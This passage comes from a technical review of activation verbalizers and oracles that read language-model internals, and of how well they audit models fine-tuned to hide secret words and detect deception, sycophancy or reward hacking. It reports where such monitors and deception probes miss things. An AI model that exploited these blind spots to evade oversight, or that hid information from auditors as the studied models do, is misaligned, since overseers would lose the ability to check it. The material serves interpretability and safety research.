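| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions tend to start with a text's genre, a pattern that comes from the warm start, and mention its subject only in passing. One description began with a "blog-style article tone" and mentioned financial advice afterwards. The agent treated the repeated references to format as the main finding, and its conclusions rarely included the bad intent behind the advice.

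Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further on differences, adding a bonus to the reward when a description contained the secret word. They trained on six of the words and tested on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent. Other models' words mostly appeared in less than 2 percent of descriptions, so the verbalizer had not just learned to list common nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent. The bonus requires knowing the training models' secret words, so it brings back the labels that NLAs were meant to avoid. For Qwen, it also made the descriptions less likely to mention that the model was hiding something.

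## Does the description tell more than the input text does?

The target model computes its activations from the input text, so a verbalizer may answer a question correctly just by recovering that text and answering from it. Someone who already has the text learns nothing new from such an answer. In a study posted in September 2025 and revised for the ICML conference in 2026, Li and colleagues tested how much of the verbalizers' published success could be explained by recovery of the input text.

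They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting. Most of their experiments make a simpler comparison, between a verbalizer that receives activations and a model that receives only the input text.

### A baseline without activations

The first experiment reuses the attribute questions from *Patchscopes* and *LatentQA*. One input is the fragment "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the question asks for the dish's country of origin. The verbalizer receives the fragment's activations and the question. The baseline, which is the same language model without extra training, receives the fragment itself and the question. Either answer counts as correct if "Spain" appears within 20 tokens.

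The 64 percent tie mentioned earlier between LIT and the text-only baseline was on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. On Ministral-8B-Instruct, the baseline reached 68 percent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. The Patchscopes figures are unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the Llama jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the Patchscopes average rose to 49 percent, still well below the baseline.

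The LIT verbalizer never sees the fragment, so it must get something from the activations to score 64 percent. Recovering the word "paella" would be enough, because the verbalizer already knows where paella comes from. Perhaps the target model had already worked out "Spain" and the verbalizer read that, but the score would be the same. A benchmark that a text-only reader can solve equally well therefore can't show whether the verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

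In this case, LIT answered that paella's country of origin is the Balearic Islands. It seems to have picked up the words of the fragment, although Li and colleagues selected the example because it was a failure.

### Rebuilding the input from the activations

The baseline has the text but the verbalizer has only activations, so the argument also requires evidence that the activations contain enough of the text to answer from.

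Li and colleagues trained separate models to recover the input text from its activations, a task called text inversion. They trained these inverters on activations from layer 15 of Llama, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. They then applied the inverters to the attribute questions, which were not in the training data, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama that had no access to the activations.

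With the activations from every token, the inverter reproduced the text almost word for word. Its BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale up to 100, was 95. These are the results on the questions:

| Relation | LIT, from activations (%) | Llama, from original text (%) | Llama, from rebuilt text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
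| Athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Company that makes a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 43 | 42 |

The rebuilt text scores within a point of the original on every relation. LIT beats both by a statistically significant seven or eight points on the two questions about athletes. LIT may be reading something more than the text, but the differences could also come from the format. LIT was trained to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

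Li and colleagues ran one comparison that might have settled this. They fine-tuned a Llama on the LatentQA data with text in place of activations, so it should have learned the same brief style. On rebuilt text, it got only 52 percent of positions and 39 percent of sports right. Fine-tuning on text seems to have hurt it for other reasons, so LIT's lead on athletes remains unexplained. Li and colleagues state that inversion always beats verbalization when both use a single layer, but LIT still leads on these two relations in their layer 15 results.

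A single activation holds much less of the text. The better of the two inverters for this case, a T5 model, reached a BLEU score of 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a phrase about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005, keeping the kind of statement and the year but not the stadium's name. Llama could still answer about 30 percent of the questions from text rebuilt this way, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes. The Patchscopes score allows one attempt for each injection layer, and it fell to about 10 percent with a single source layer and a single injection layer.

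The experiment shows that recovering the input text would be enough to get LIT's scores, but not that LIT's verbalizer works this way. Nothing in its training requires it to recover the text before answering. Testing whether a verbalizer can do more than recover the text requires questions that the text doesn't answer.

### PersonaQA: facts that only the target model has learned

To test whether a verbalizer can report facts that aren't in the input text, Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country, a sport, a board game, a music genre, a food and a drink. They fine-tuned the target model on 36,000 texts written by language models, 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. The target model then reads only "My name is", followed by one of the names, and the verbalizer receives the activations and completes a phrase such as "The favorite sport of". The input contains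 none of the facts, so a verbalizer that hasn't seen the texts has to get them from the activations or guess.

Guessing can work surprisingly well if the facts fit the name. The dataset therefore has three versions:

| Version | Name | Country | Favourite sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball |

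The shuffled version serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because it breaks the link that a decoder could exploit without reading the representation. The averages over all six attributes are:

| Version | Text only (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT seems to have recovered each person's name and guessed a country to suit it, rather than reading the country the target model had learned. It named the right country for 72 percent of people in the first version, twice the rate of the text-only baseline, but for only 3 percent in the shuffled version. The target model had learned its facts in the same way in both versions, so if LIT had read the learned countries in the first, it should have been able to read them in the second too.

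Patchscopes does better than LIT on the shuffled facts, mainly on sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, because these categories have few common answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

### When the verbalizer's knowledge conflicts with the target's

In the shuffled version, the two models also have conflicting information. The target model has learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, while the verbalizer's general knowledge suggests Pakistan. Li and colleagues graded the verbalizer's answers against both the original and the shuffled facts, and the answers matched the original facts better. So the verbalizer tended to describe what it already associated with the name, even though the activations came from a model that had learned otherwise.

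There is a possible defence of the verbalizer. The activations may not contain "France" at all. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the prompt calls for it, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't raise the question of where he comes from. When Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned the fantasy facts, they used prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", which do call for retrieval. The target mostly answered those correctly, but that doesn't establish what its activations hold after a bare introduction. (It also means that the facts are not privileged in the strict sense, because one can get them by asking the target model.)

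A linear probe can help test this defence. Li and colleagues built a larger fantasy world with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained probes on the target's activations for 160 of the people and tested them on the other 40. The probes were right 25 percent of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 18 percent for countries to 38 percent for foods. A random guess among ten options is right 10 percent of the time, and always naming the most common answer could do better. The results table omits this second baseline, so the probes are only weak evidence that the facts are in the activations.

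The verbalizers may therefore have scored zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy either because the activations didn't contain the facts or because the verbalizers failed to read them. The test was also very hard, since the verbalizers had to produce invented words they had never seen, such as "Zephyrball".

Li and colleagues removed this last difficulty by fine-tuning the verbalizer on texts about the fantasy world as well. They then gave it activations from two target models, one that had learned about the fantasy world and an ordinary Llama that knew nothing about it:

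| Decoder | Target knows the fantasy world (%) | Target does not know it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 24 | 27 |
| Patchscopes | 35 | 37 |
| Linear probe | 25 | not tested |

These are again averages over the six attributes. The verbalizers scored no better when the target model had learned the facts than when it hadn't, so the scores in the first column are not evidence that the verbalizers read anything the target had learned. The two conditions may not be strictly comparable, because the first used people held out of training, while the paper describes the second as using names that the verbalizer knows.

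A verbalizer that has to choose from ten options will sometimes guess right, so Li and colleagues are too strict in saying that a faithful one should have scored zero in the second column. The more important result for users is that the verbalizer gave confident-looking facts about Gravos Brixuna while reading a model that had no information about him.

### The result from *Activation Oracles*

The 2026 version of the study still tests only LIT and Patchscopes, so methods with broader training could challenge its general conclusion that verbalizers may be limited to their own world knowledge. *Activation Oracles* challenges it using a rebuilt version of the PersonaQA dataset. The oracles' accuracy was about 5 to 14 percent on open-weight models and about 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5.

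The oracle is never given the biographies, so it can't recall facts about an invented person and has to read them from the activations or guess. Whether 14 percent is impressive depends on how often guesses succeed. Guessing could explain 14 percent if the answer is one of a few popular sports, but it would be unlikely to explain even 5 percent if the answer is an unusual invented word.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the highest achievable score may be below 100 percent. The target model may have learned only some of the facts, and a prompt that contains just a name may bring only some of those into the activations. An oracle that gets 35 percent right without guessing has read nearly everything available if the activations hold 40 percent of the facts, but has missed about two-thirds if they hold all of them. For the same reason, the higher score on Haiku doesn't show that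 Haiku's oracle is better at reading activations. Haiku may have learned the biographies better, or the name may have brought more of the facts into its activations.

Together with the secret-word audits, where the prompt was the same for every secret, this result shows that a verbalizer can sometimes report something missing from both the input text and its own weights. That is enough to reject the strongest form of the objection. The more practical form remains, which is that a user can't tell whether a given answer came from the activation. On Haiku, where the oracle did best, about 65 percent of its answers were wrong. The tests with invented people also don't show what happens when the oracle has a strong prior, as LIT's verbalizer did about Mohammad Aziz.

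The revised study doesn't address any of this or cite *Activation Oracles*. But it recommends that future work look for ways to extract information that the verbalizer lacks, which the oracles appear to do in part. Li and colleagues note that they worked only with models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly with question answering, and they don't claim that verbalizers can never provide insight.

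### Are natural language autoencoders summarizers?

An NLA's descriptions can also mostly restate the input text. Audrey Anurin examined this in a 2026 post, *Natural Language Autoencoders Are Summarizers, But Do They Have to Be?*, which Denamganaï summarizes.

Anurin gave descriptions written by one model's verbalizer to a different model's reconstructor, and they remained usable. Descriptions full of details peculiar to the first model should have been of little use to the second, because each reconstructor trains with its own verbalizer and the two target models have different activation spaces. The drop in FVE from the swap was equivalent to undoing roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. If that training had raised an NLA's FVE from 0.40 to 0.70, for example, descriptions from the other model would lower it to between 0.52 and 0.64.

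Both models read the same text, so that is the obvious thing for the descriptions to have in common. Denamganaï reports that Anurin attributes much of the NLAs' success at reconstruction to ordinary summaries of the text. The descriptions also rely heavily on made-up quotations from the input. These can still help a reconstructor, as the false but related claims did in the earlier deletion test.

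This is good evidence that the released NLAs mostly summarize the input text, but it doesn't show that they do only that. Two models may reach the same intermediate conclusion from the same text. If both plan to end a line with "rabbit", a description that mentions the plan will help both reconstructors even though the word isn't in the prompt. The part of the gain lost in the exchange could reflect something specific to the first model, or only its verbalizer's habits of phrasing.

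Anurin also measured how well the descriptions revealed behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE, but the descriptions' success at revealing these behaviours fell or fluctuated. This result may matter more to an auditor than the exchange between models, because a summary of the prompt would leave out such behaviours.

If the descriptions are largely summaries, some high scores become less informative. Slava Chalnev's version of the method could match a description to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Decent summaries of the texts could also make this matching possible, because the 1,000 texts are about different things. Denamganaï interprets the perfect score in the 320 comparisons with other conversations the same way.

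The harder comparisons in that experiment, between a description and a copy with one false claim, also lack a text-only control. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". A model that read the conversation could presumably spot the error at once, but Denamganaï has not yet tested this. If such a model scored close to 100 percent, the NLA's 60 percent would look worse, because the task wouldn't require access to activations.

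### What a convincing experiment needs

Denamganaï offers a precise way to say where access to activations could help. Let π be a forward pass, including the model's weights and its input, and let A(π) be the set of statements that are true of it. Someone who monitors the model sees only some part of this, X(π), such as the transcript or one activation. The statements that this settles are those that hold in every forward pass that would have looked the same:

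A_X = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = X(π) }

The transcript is enough to establish that the user is asking about trademarks, but not that the model's secret word is "gold", because a model with the secret word "moon" could have produced the same transcript. A monitor with both the transcript and the activations can beat a monitor with the transcript alone only on statements that the transcript leaves open. On statements that can be checked from the transcript, a verbalizer that receives only activations can do worse than the transcript-only monitor, since an activation may not preserve every detail of the text.

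The test should therefore keep the text fixed and vary the model's internal state. Then a text-only reader can't do better than chance. Denamganaï lists three ways to produce such pairs:

- Steer the activations towards a persona while the transcript stays the same. This gives the most control, but the steered activations may be unlike anything the verbalizer saw in training.
- Put the persona in an instruction and remove it from the transcript that the text-only reader sees. This is more natural, and resembles the persona test in *LatentQA*, but the information still entered the model as text.
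- Fine-tune the model to have the trait. This comes closest to traits that a model acquires in ordinary training.

In each case, researchers also need to confirm, without using the verbalizer, that the state is present. They could have someone judge what the model goes on to write, or train a probe and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. The zeros on PersonaQA are hard to interpret because the evidence that the state is present is weak there.

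The verbalizer's own knowledge should point to a different answer from the target's. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently, and checking whether the verbalizer changes its response when it receives the target's activations. The shuffled facts could be used like this. Suppose that researchers trained one target model to believe that Mohammad Aziz is French and another that he is Kenyan, and kept an unmodified copy:

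| Activations from | Answer if the verbalizer reads the target | Answer if it relies on the name |
|---|---|---|
| Model that learned "France" | France | Pakistan |
| Model that learned "Kenya" | Kenya | Pakistan |
| Unmodified model | no learned country to report | Pakistan |

The unmodified model is an important control. If the verbalizer also outputs "France" when it reads that model's activations, its correct answer in the first row doesn't show that it read the target's knowledge. If Li and colleagues had reported only the verbalizer's score on the target with knowledge of the fantasy world, that 24 percent could have looked like a modest success.

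For a fair comparison, the text-only reader should be the same language model as the verbalizer, with comparable training and the same limits on its answers. Researchers should also ask the target model directly, since information is privileged only if prompting can't reveal it. Otherwise, an apparent gain from activations may only reflect a better way of asking. Denamganaï cites a benchmark called Pando that controls for this by training some target models to explain themselves truthfully, some to give no explanation and some to give a misleading one.

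In tests on realistic transcripts, a monitor can often work out part of the answer from the text alone, so the useful measure is how much better it does when it also sees the verbalizer's description. Parrack and colleagues introduced this kind of measure in 2025 for linear probes that detect deception. Denamganaï reports that they found only a weak gain, and that adding the probe's scores made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the text was enough to check the statements.

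## Wrong answers given with confidence, and attempts to reduce them

An oracle's answers sound equally confident whether they are based on the activation or made up. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer with little evidence. Researchers who tried the released oracles on their own problems soon encountered the same problem. Later work has tried to measure oracles' confidence, retrain them, or change how they produce answers.

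### The released oracles on safety tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks a safety researcher might use them for. The target model was usually Qwen3-32B working through a problem, and the activations came from the middle of the network.

| Task for the oracle | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe the model's reasoning | 49 percent of 77 answers were vague or generic |
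| Say whether the user's opinion swayed the answer | AUROC 0.60 |
| Predict whether the model will answer A or B | AUROC 0.55 |
| Predict the result of a calculation | The same few numbers for every problem |
| Notice that a problem lacks a necessary figure | Same verdict with and without the figure in 53 of 54 cases |
| Explain why the model is about to change course | About 10 percent of answers correct and specific |

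Vague answers are hard to use because almost nothing could prove them wrong. The specific ones were often false. When Qwen was counting the ways to arrange plates around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Asked for the result of a calculation, it kept offering 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. (The right number may have been high on its list of likely continuations, which the researchers didn't check.)

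The missing-figure test keeps the text the same while the model's state varies. The researchers ran Qwen on complete and incomplete versions of a problem, found phrases that occur in both runs, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. The oracle's output described information as missing in 59 percent of the complete cases and never identified the missing figure in the incomplete ones. But Qwen may not have detected the gap either, in which case the activations contained no information about it.

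The change-of-course test used points where Qwen writes something like "Wait" and revises its reasoning. Ten percent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed the ones a language model could work out from the preceding text. The researchers also edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would change course for a different reason, but kept the words at the tested position the same. In 15 such cases, whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before that position. This looks like text inversion, although the oracle did get the word from the activations.

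Some answers seem to have come from the question rather than the activations. Qwen avoids or misrepresents certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. When asked whether Qwen was hiding information, the oracle distinguished three sensitive prompts from ordinary ones every time, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when it received no activations at all. It has the same background knowledge as Qwen, and its training seems to have made it less likely to withhold that knowledge.

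The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. Given four possible reasons for a change of course, it picked the right one in 66 percent of 15 cases, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the words at the tested position. The difference of about three questions is too small to be conclusive, but larger experiments later found the same advantage.

### When an oracle always says "No"

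Bauer and colleagues argue that the poor results on sycophancy, where a model adapts its answer to please the user, are largely an artefact of scoring. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation contains. Suppose the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is −1 on sycophantic responses and −3 on honest ones. The oracle answers "No" to both and gets half of them right, although a threshold of −2 would separate them perfectly. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83.

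The question's wording matters for the same reason. Asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" changes how likely the oracle is to output "Yes", which could shift accuracy by 20 points. The AUROC changes much less because it depends only on the order of the scores.

This explains less about the original trial than it seems to, because that trial's 0.60 was already an AUROC. If Jakkli and colleagues calculated it from the oracle's written answers, the objection holds. Otherwise the gap must have another cause, such as the different test or the small sample. With 10 sycophantic and 10 honest cases, an AUROC of 0.60 is hard to distinguish from chance.

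Later users have adopted this kind of scoring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the oracle's scores for those two words instead of using a written answer. It averages the results over both orders of the options, because the oracle may be biased towards the option listed last.

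### What calibration means

A confidence measure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers given at 80 percent confidence, 80 should be correct. If only 50 are, the oracle is overconfident, and someone who acts on those answers will be wrong half the time.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, here ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

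ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers at 80 percent confidence, of which 50 are right, and another 100 at 30 percent, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

A confidence measure can have a low ECE and still give no help in choosing which answers to believe. For example, an oracle that is right 40 percent of the time and always reports 40 percent confidence has an ECE of 0. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, with correct answers as the positive cases and confidence as the score.

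### Five measures of an oracle's confidence

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five measures on the secret-word task, where the prompt can't supply the answer. They used oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Twenty secret words, 100 prompts and three questions gave 6,000 samples per oracle. The ranges below cover all four:

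| Measure | How it works | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The oracle writes its confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.404–0.531 | 0.562–0.783 |
| Fixed labels | Probability that the oracle would call its confidence "very high", out of five labels | 0.635–0.813 | 0.069–0.425 |
| Token probability | Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.666–0.905 | 0.037–0.255 |
| Agreement | Share of 20 sampled answers that give the most common word | 0.724–0.887 | 0.057–0.177 |
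| Forced choice | Probability of the best candidate among the 20 secret words | 0.922–0.959 | 0.078–0.131 |

The confidence an oracle states is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100 percent confidence for both the right answer and the wrong one, but agreement between samples was 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

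The oracle still contains some information about whether its answers are correct. The most likely of the five confidence labels is nearly always "very high", but the probability of that label varies with whether the answer is right. Torrielli and colleagues think the oracle has kept chat models' tendency to state high confidence regardless of accuracy.

Forced choice also raises accuracy. The oracle is right 22 to 43 percent of the time with free text and 53 to 65 percent of the time with forced choice. Nearly all of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying its own question, or wrote nothing. With forced choice, it picked the right word in 32 to 48 percent of these cases, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The oracle had therefore received usable information that its written answer did not include.

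This requires knowing the candidates, and the confidence is calibrated only for models whose secret is among them. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the 20 words, so an oracle that reads a model with no secret, or with a different one, must still assign all its probability to words on the list. Every target in the study had one of the 20 words as its secret, so the results don't show how confident the oracle is when there is no secret.

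Without a list, agreement among sampled answers is the safest choice. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how much the answers vary. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B, and five words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

Torrielli and colleagues also recommend rescaling the token probability when there is more labelled data, because it needs one answer instead of 20. But their results show that the rescaling may not carry over to new words. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell to about 0.02 when the labelled and test samples shared the same secret words, but only to about 0.13 when the test words were new. The rescaling carried over better on the two 27B models. One difficulty is that some words are far easier to read than others. With agreement as the method, Qwen3-8B's oracle found "moon" 83 percent of the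 time and "rock" 12 percent.

### Retraining the oracle

Bauer and colleagues changed the oracle itself, with new questions, additional layers and stronger injection. They measured the effect on AObench, which they built around the failures that Jakkli and colleagues had reported. Its 11 tests fall roughly into four groups:

| What the tests check | Tests |
|---|---|
| Quality of the description | Whether it is specific, whether it is obviously wrong, and whether it names the right subject area |
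| The model's reasoning | A coming change of course, the answer it would give if interrupted, a number in a calculation, and missing information |
| Traits and influences | A secret word, a persona, and sycophancy |
| Use of the activations | Whether the answer changes when the same words come from different contexts |

The new questions at first made the oracle invent more, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to its making more specific claims. With the other changes, the score for avoiding inventions rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Doubling the injection strength alone raised it from 79 to 85 percent. The score for specificity, adjusted so that chance is 0, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so many answers were still vague. These scores come partly from language models used as judges, which Bauer and colleagues warn are unreliable on open-ended answers.

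This attempt to improve the reading seems to have partly succeeded, judging by the last test in the table. In that test, the oracle receives activations from identical words in different contexts, as in the missing-figure experiment, and the retrained version responds considerably more to the difference. But an oracle can pass by recovering the preceding text, which differs between the contexts, so a higher score doesn't mean that it reads anything beyond the text.

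Bauer and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard the result as strong evidence.

Part of the original failure came from giving the oracle too few activations, since Jakkli and colleagues had supplied only a handful. When explaining Qwen3-8B's changes of course, the unmodified oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text with about 20 activations, and did better with 50. More activations also reveal more of the surrounding text, so part of this gain may again come from text inversion.

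Training directly for good answers worked less well. When Bauer and colleagues tried direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, the oracle often collapsed into repeating similar outputs. Reinforcement learning improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. The language model that judged the answers could not reliably distinguish good ones from bad, even with written criteria.

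Changing the training data can also improve one skill while weakening others. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared two versions of an oracle on five tests. Training on the paper's own data raised the AUROC for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, from 0.808 to 0.950. The other four scores fell, and the average dropped from 0.849 to 0.817.

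### Keeping only the answers that agree

Bauer and colleagues also propose a filter that needs no training. They ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word test, 46.6 percent of answers were right without the filter. The filter kept answers in 19.4 percent of cases, and 94.3 percent of those were right.

Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 wrong. Without it, there would be 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The filter removes nearly all of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. It only withholds doubtful answers and doesn't improve the reading of any activation. This suits someone who wants a few reliable leads, but not someone who needs to know whether a particular model has a secret.

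The filter catches only errors that vary from one sample to the next, so it misses mistakes that the oracle makes consistently, such as answering 10 for every calculation or inferring a person's country from his name. On the secret-word task, Torrielli and colleagues found that answers copied from the prompt or the question usually had lower agreement than correct ones. A strong prior could produce much higher agreement.

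### Training on the model under audit

Bauer and colleagues also suggest training oracles on activations from fine-tuned models, which might make them better at finding what fine-tuning changed. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make them worse at it. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies in the usual way.

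On models that gave hints about their word and had no general chat in their fine-tuning data, the results were:

| Oracle's training activations | Names the hidden word (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 94 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 |

A linear probe could still find the hidden word in the oracle's internal activations, but the later layers, where the oracle forms its answer, suppressed it. This is probably because every training activation contained a trace of the word, such as "leaf", whatever the text was about. The trace never helped to predict the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

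An auditor who adapts an oracle to a suspicious model could make the oracle unable to detect what makes that model different. This is another reason not to treat an oracle's failure to report something as evidence that it is absent.

### Rebuilding the text before answering

An oracle reads the activation and answers the question in a single step, so a user can't tell where an error arose. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from answering with a method called AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization). A model called the inverter reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from one activation, taken at the text's last token, without being given any question. A second language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

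The first stage is text inversion by design. The inverter initially learns to reproduce the source text word for word, with the same loss for every token. DPO then teaches it which content matters. For each activation h, the inverter writes eight reconstructions, and each gets a reward

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures whether a language model can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the source text's main point, and D does the same for a detail. A measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers, so an invented name lowers the reward. For example, if the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", one item matches, and A = 2 · 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

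Training takes a high-scoring reconstruction z⁺ and a low-scoring one z⁻ and minimizes

L = −log σ( β [ log π(z⁺|h)/π₀(z⁺|h) − log π(z⁻|h)/π₀(z⁻|h) ] )

Here π is the inverter being trained, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this round, σ is the logistic function, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. The loss falls as z⁺ becomes more probable relative to z⁻. The contrast matters because fine-tuning on the better reconstructions alone hardly helped.

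Zhao and colleagues retrained the older verbalizers on their own data and gave every method a single activation. These are the average scores on questions about the source text, out of 1:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| AVPO before DPO | 0.458 | 0.473 |
| AVPO after DPO | 0.608 | 0.587 |

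The inverter recovers more of the text after DPO, so reading has improved, at least for what the text said. The size of the gain is less certain, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards for G and D in training and graded the final test. AVPO was therefore trained using this grader's scores, unlike the other methods. A different grader, GPT-4.1-mini, also scored AVPO higher at identifying the intent of harmful requests, at 0.77 compared with 0.54 to 0.66 for the trained baselines.

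DPO also made the writing worse. The share of reconstructions that consisted largely of repeated phrases rose from 0.6 to 28.4 percent for Llama and from 0.3 to 55.5 percent for Mistral.

The claim about fewer inventions rests mainly on 250 one-sentence summaries of fictional patients. Three trained baselines took part, an Activation Oracle, LatentQA and UAV, an earlier method by several of the same researchers:

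| Measure | Baselines (%) | AVPO before DPO (%) | AVPO after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a name | 87–99 | 6 | 10 |
| Gives the right name | 1–9 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives the right sex | 99–100 | 96 | 70 |
| Gives the age to within two years | 32–39 | 49 | 27 |

When the original text described Ms. Montgomery, a 44-year-old with hot flashes, AVPO described a 45-year-old woman with hot flashes and gave no name. LatentQA called her Ms. Smith, and the Activation Oracle called her NAME_1, a placeholder that the scoring also counts as an invention.

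AVPO is therefore withholding names, since it almost never recovers the right one. This comes from its two-stage design. When the reconstruction contains no name, the second model can say that none is mentioned, whereas a verbalizer asked directly "What is the patient's name?" tends to supply one. Preference training isn't the cause, because AVPO invented names slightly less often before DPO. After DPO, AVPO also recovered much less about age and sex. Its 70 percent score on sex is the same as the score with no information about the patient.

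A user can inspect the reconstruction before trusting an answer based on it, which is not possible with an oracle. But the inverter is rewarded only for recovering what the source text contains. If a target model hides the word "gold" and the prompt never mentions it, the inverter is not rewarded for writing "gold", even if the activation encodes it.

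## Probes and verbalizers compared as monitors for a known property

An auditor often doesn't know what a model is hiding, so a tool that writes free text can be useful even if it is often wrong. A monitor has the narrower task of reliably flagging a known property, such as deception, in a very large number of responses. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the alarm should then trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person.

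### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A monitor needs a score for each response and a threshold for raising an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. The same statement followed both prompts, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. The probe scores every token of a new response, and the monitor averages these scores and compares the average with the threshold.

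The threshold determines the false-alarm rate. To get a rate of 1 percent, a researcher collects scores on honest responses and sets the threshold so that only 1 percent of the scores exceed it. This takes many examples, because 100 honest responses would produce only one false alarm on average.

AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so a high value can hide poor detection at the strict thresholds that monitors need. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, gives a clear example. Its linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979:

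| False alarms on neutral turns (%) | Agent runs with falsification that the probe detected (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 18.9 |

Suppose that an operator monitors 100,000 neutral turns and 100 runs with falsification. The looser threshold gives about 2,000 false alarms and 57 detections, and the stricter one gives 1,000 false alarms and 19 detections. Halving the false alarms costs two-thirds of the detections. (The agent was a Gemini model, and the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash processing its transcripts, so this probe could only pick up what the transcripts revealed.)

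### Turning a verbalizer's answer into a score

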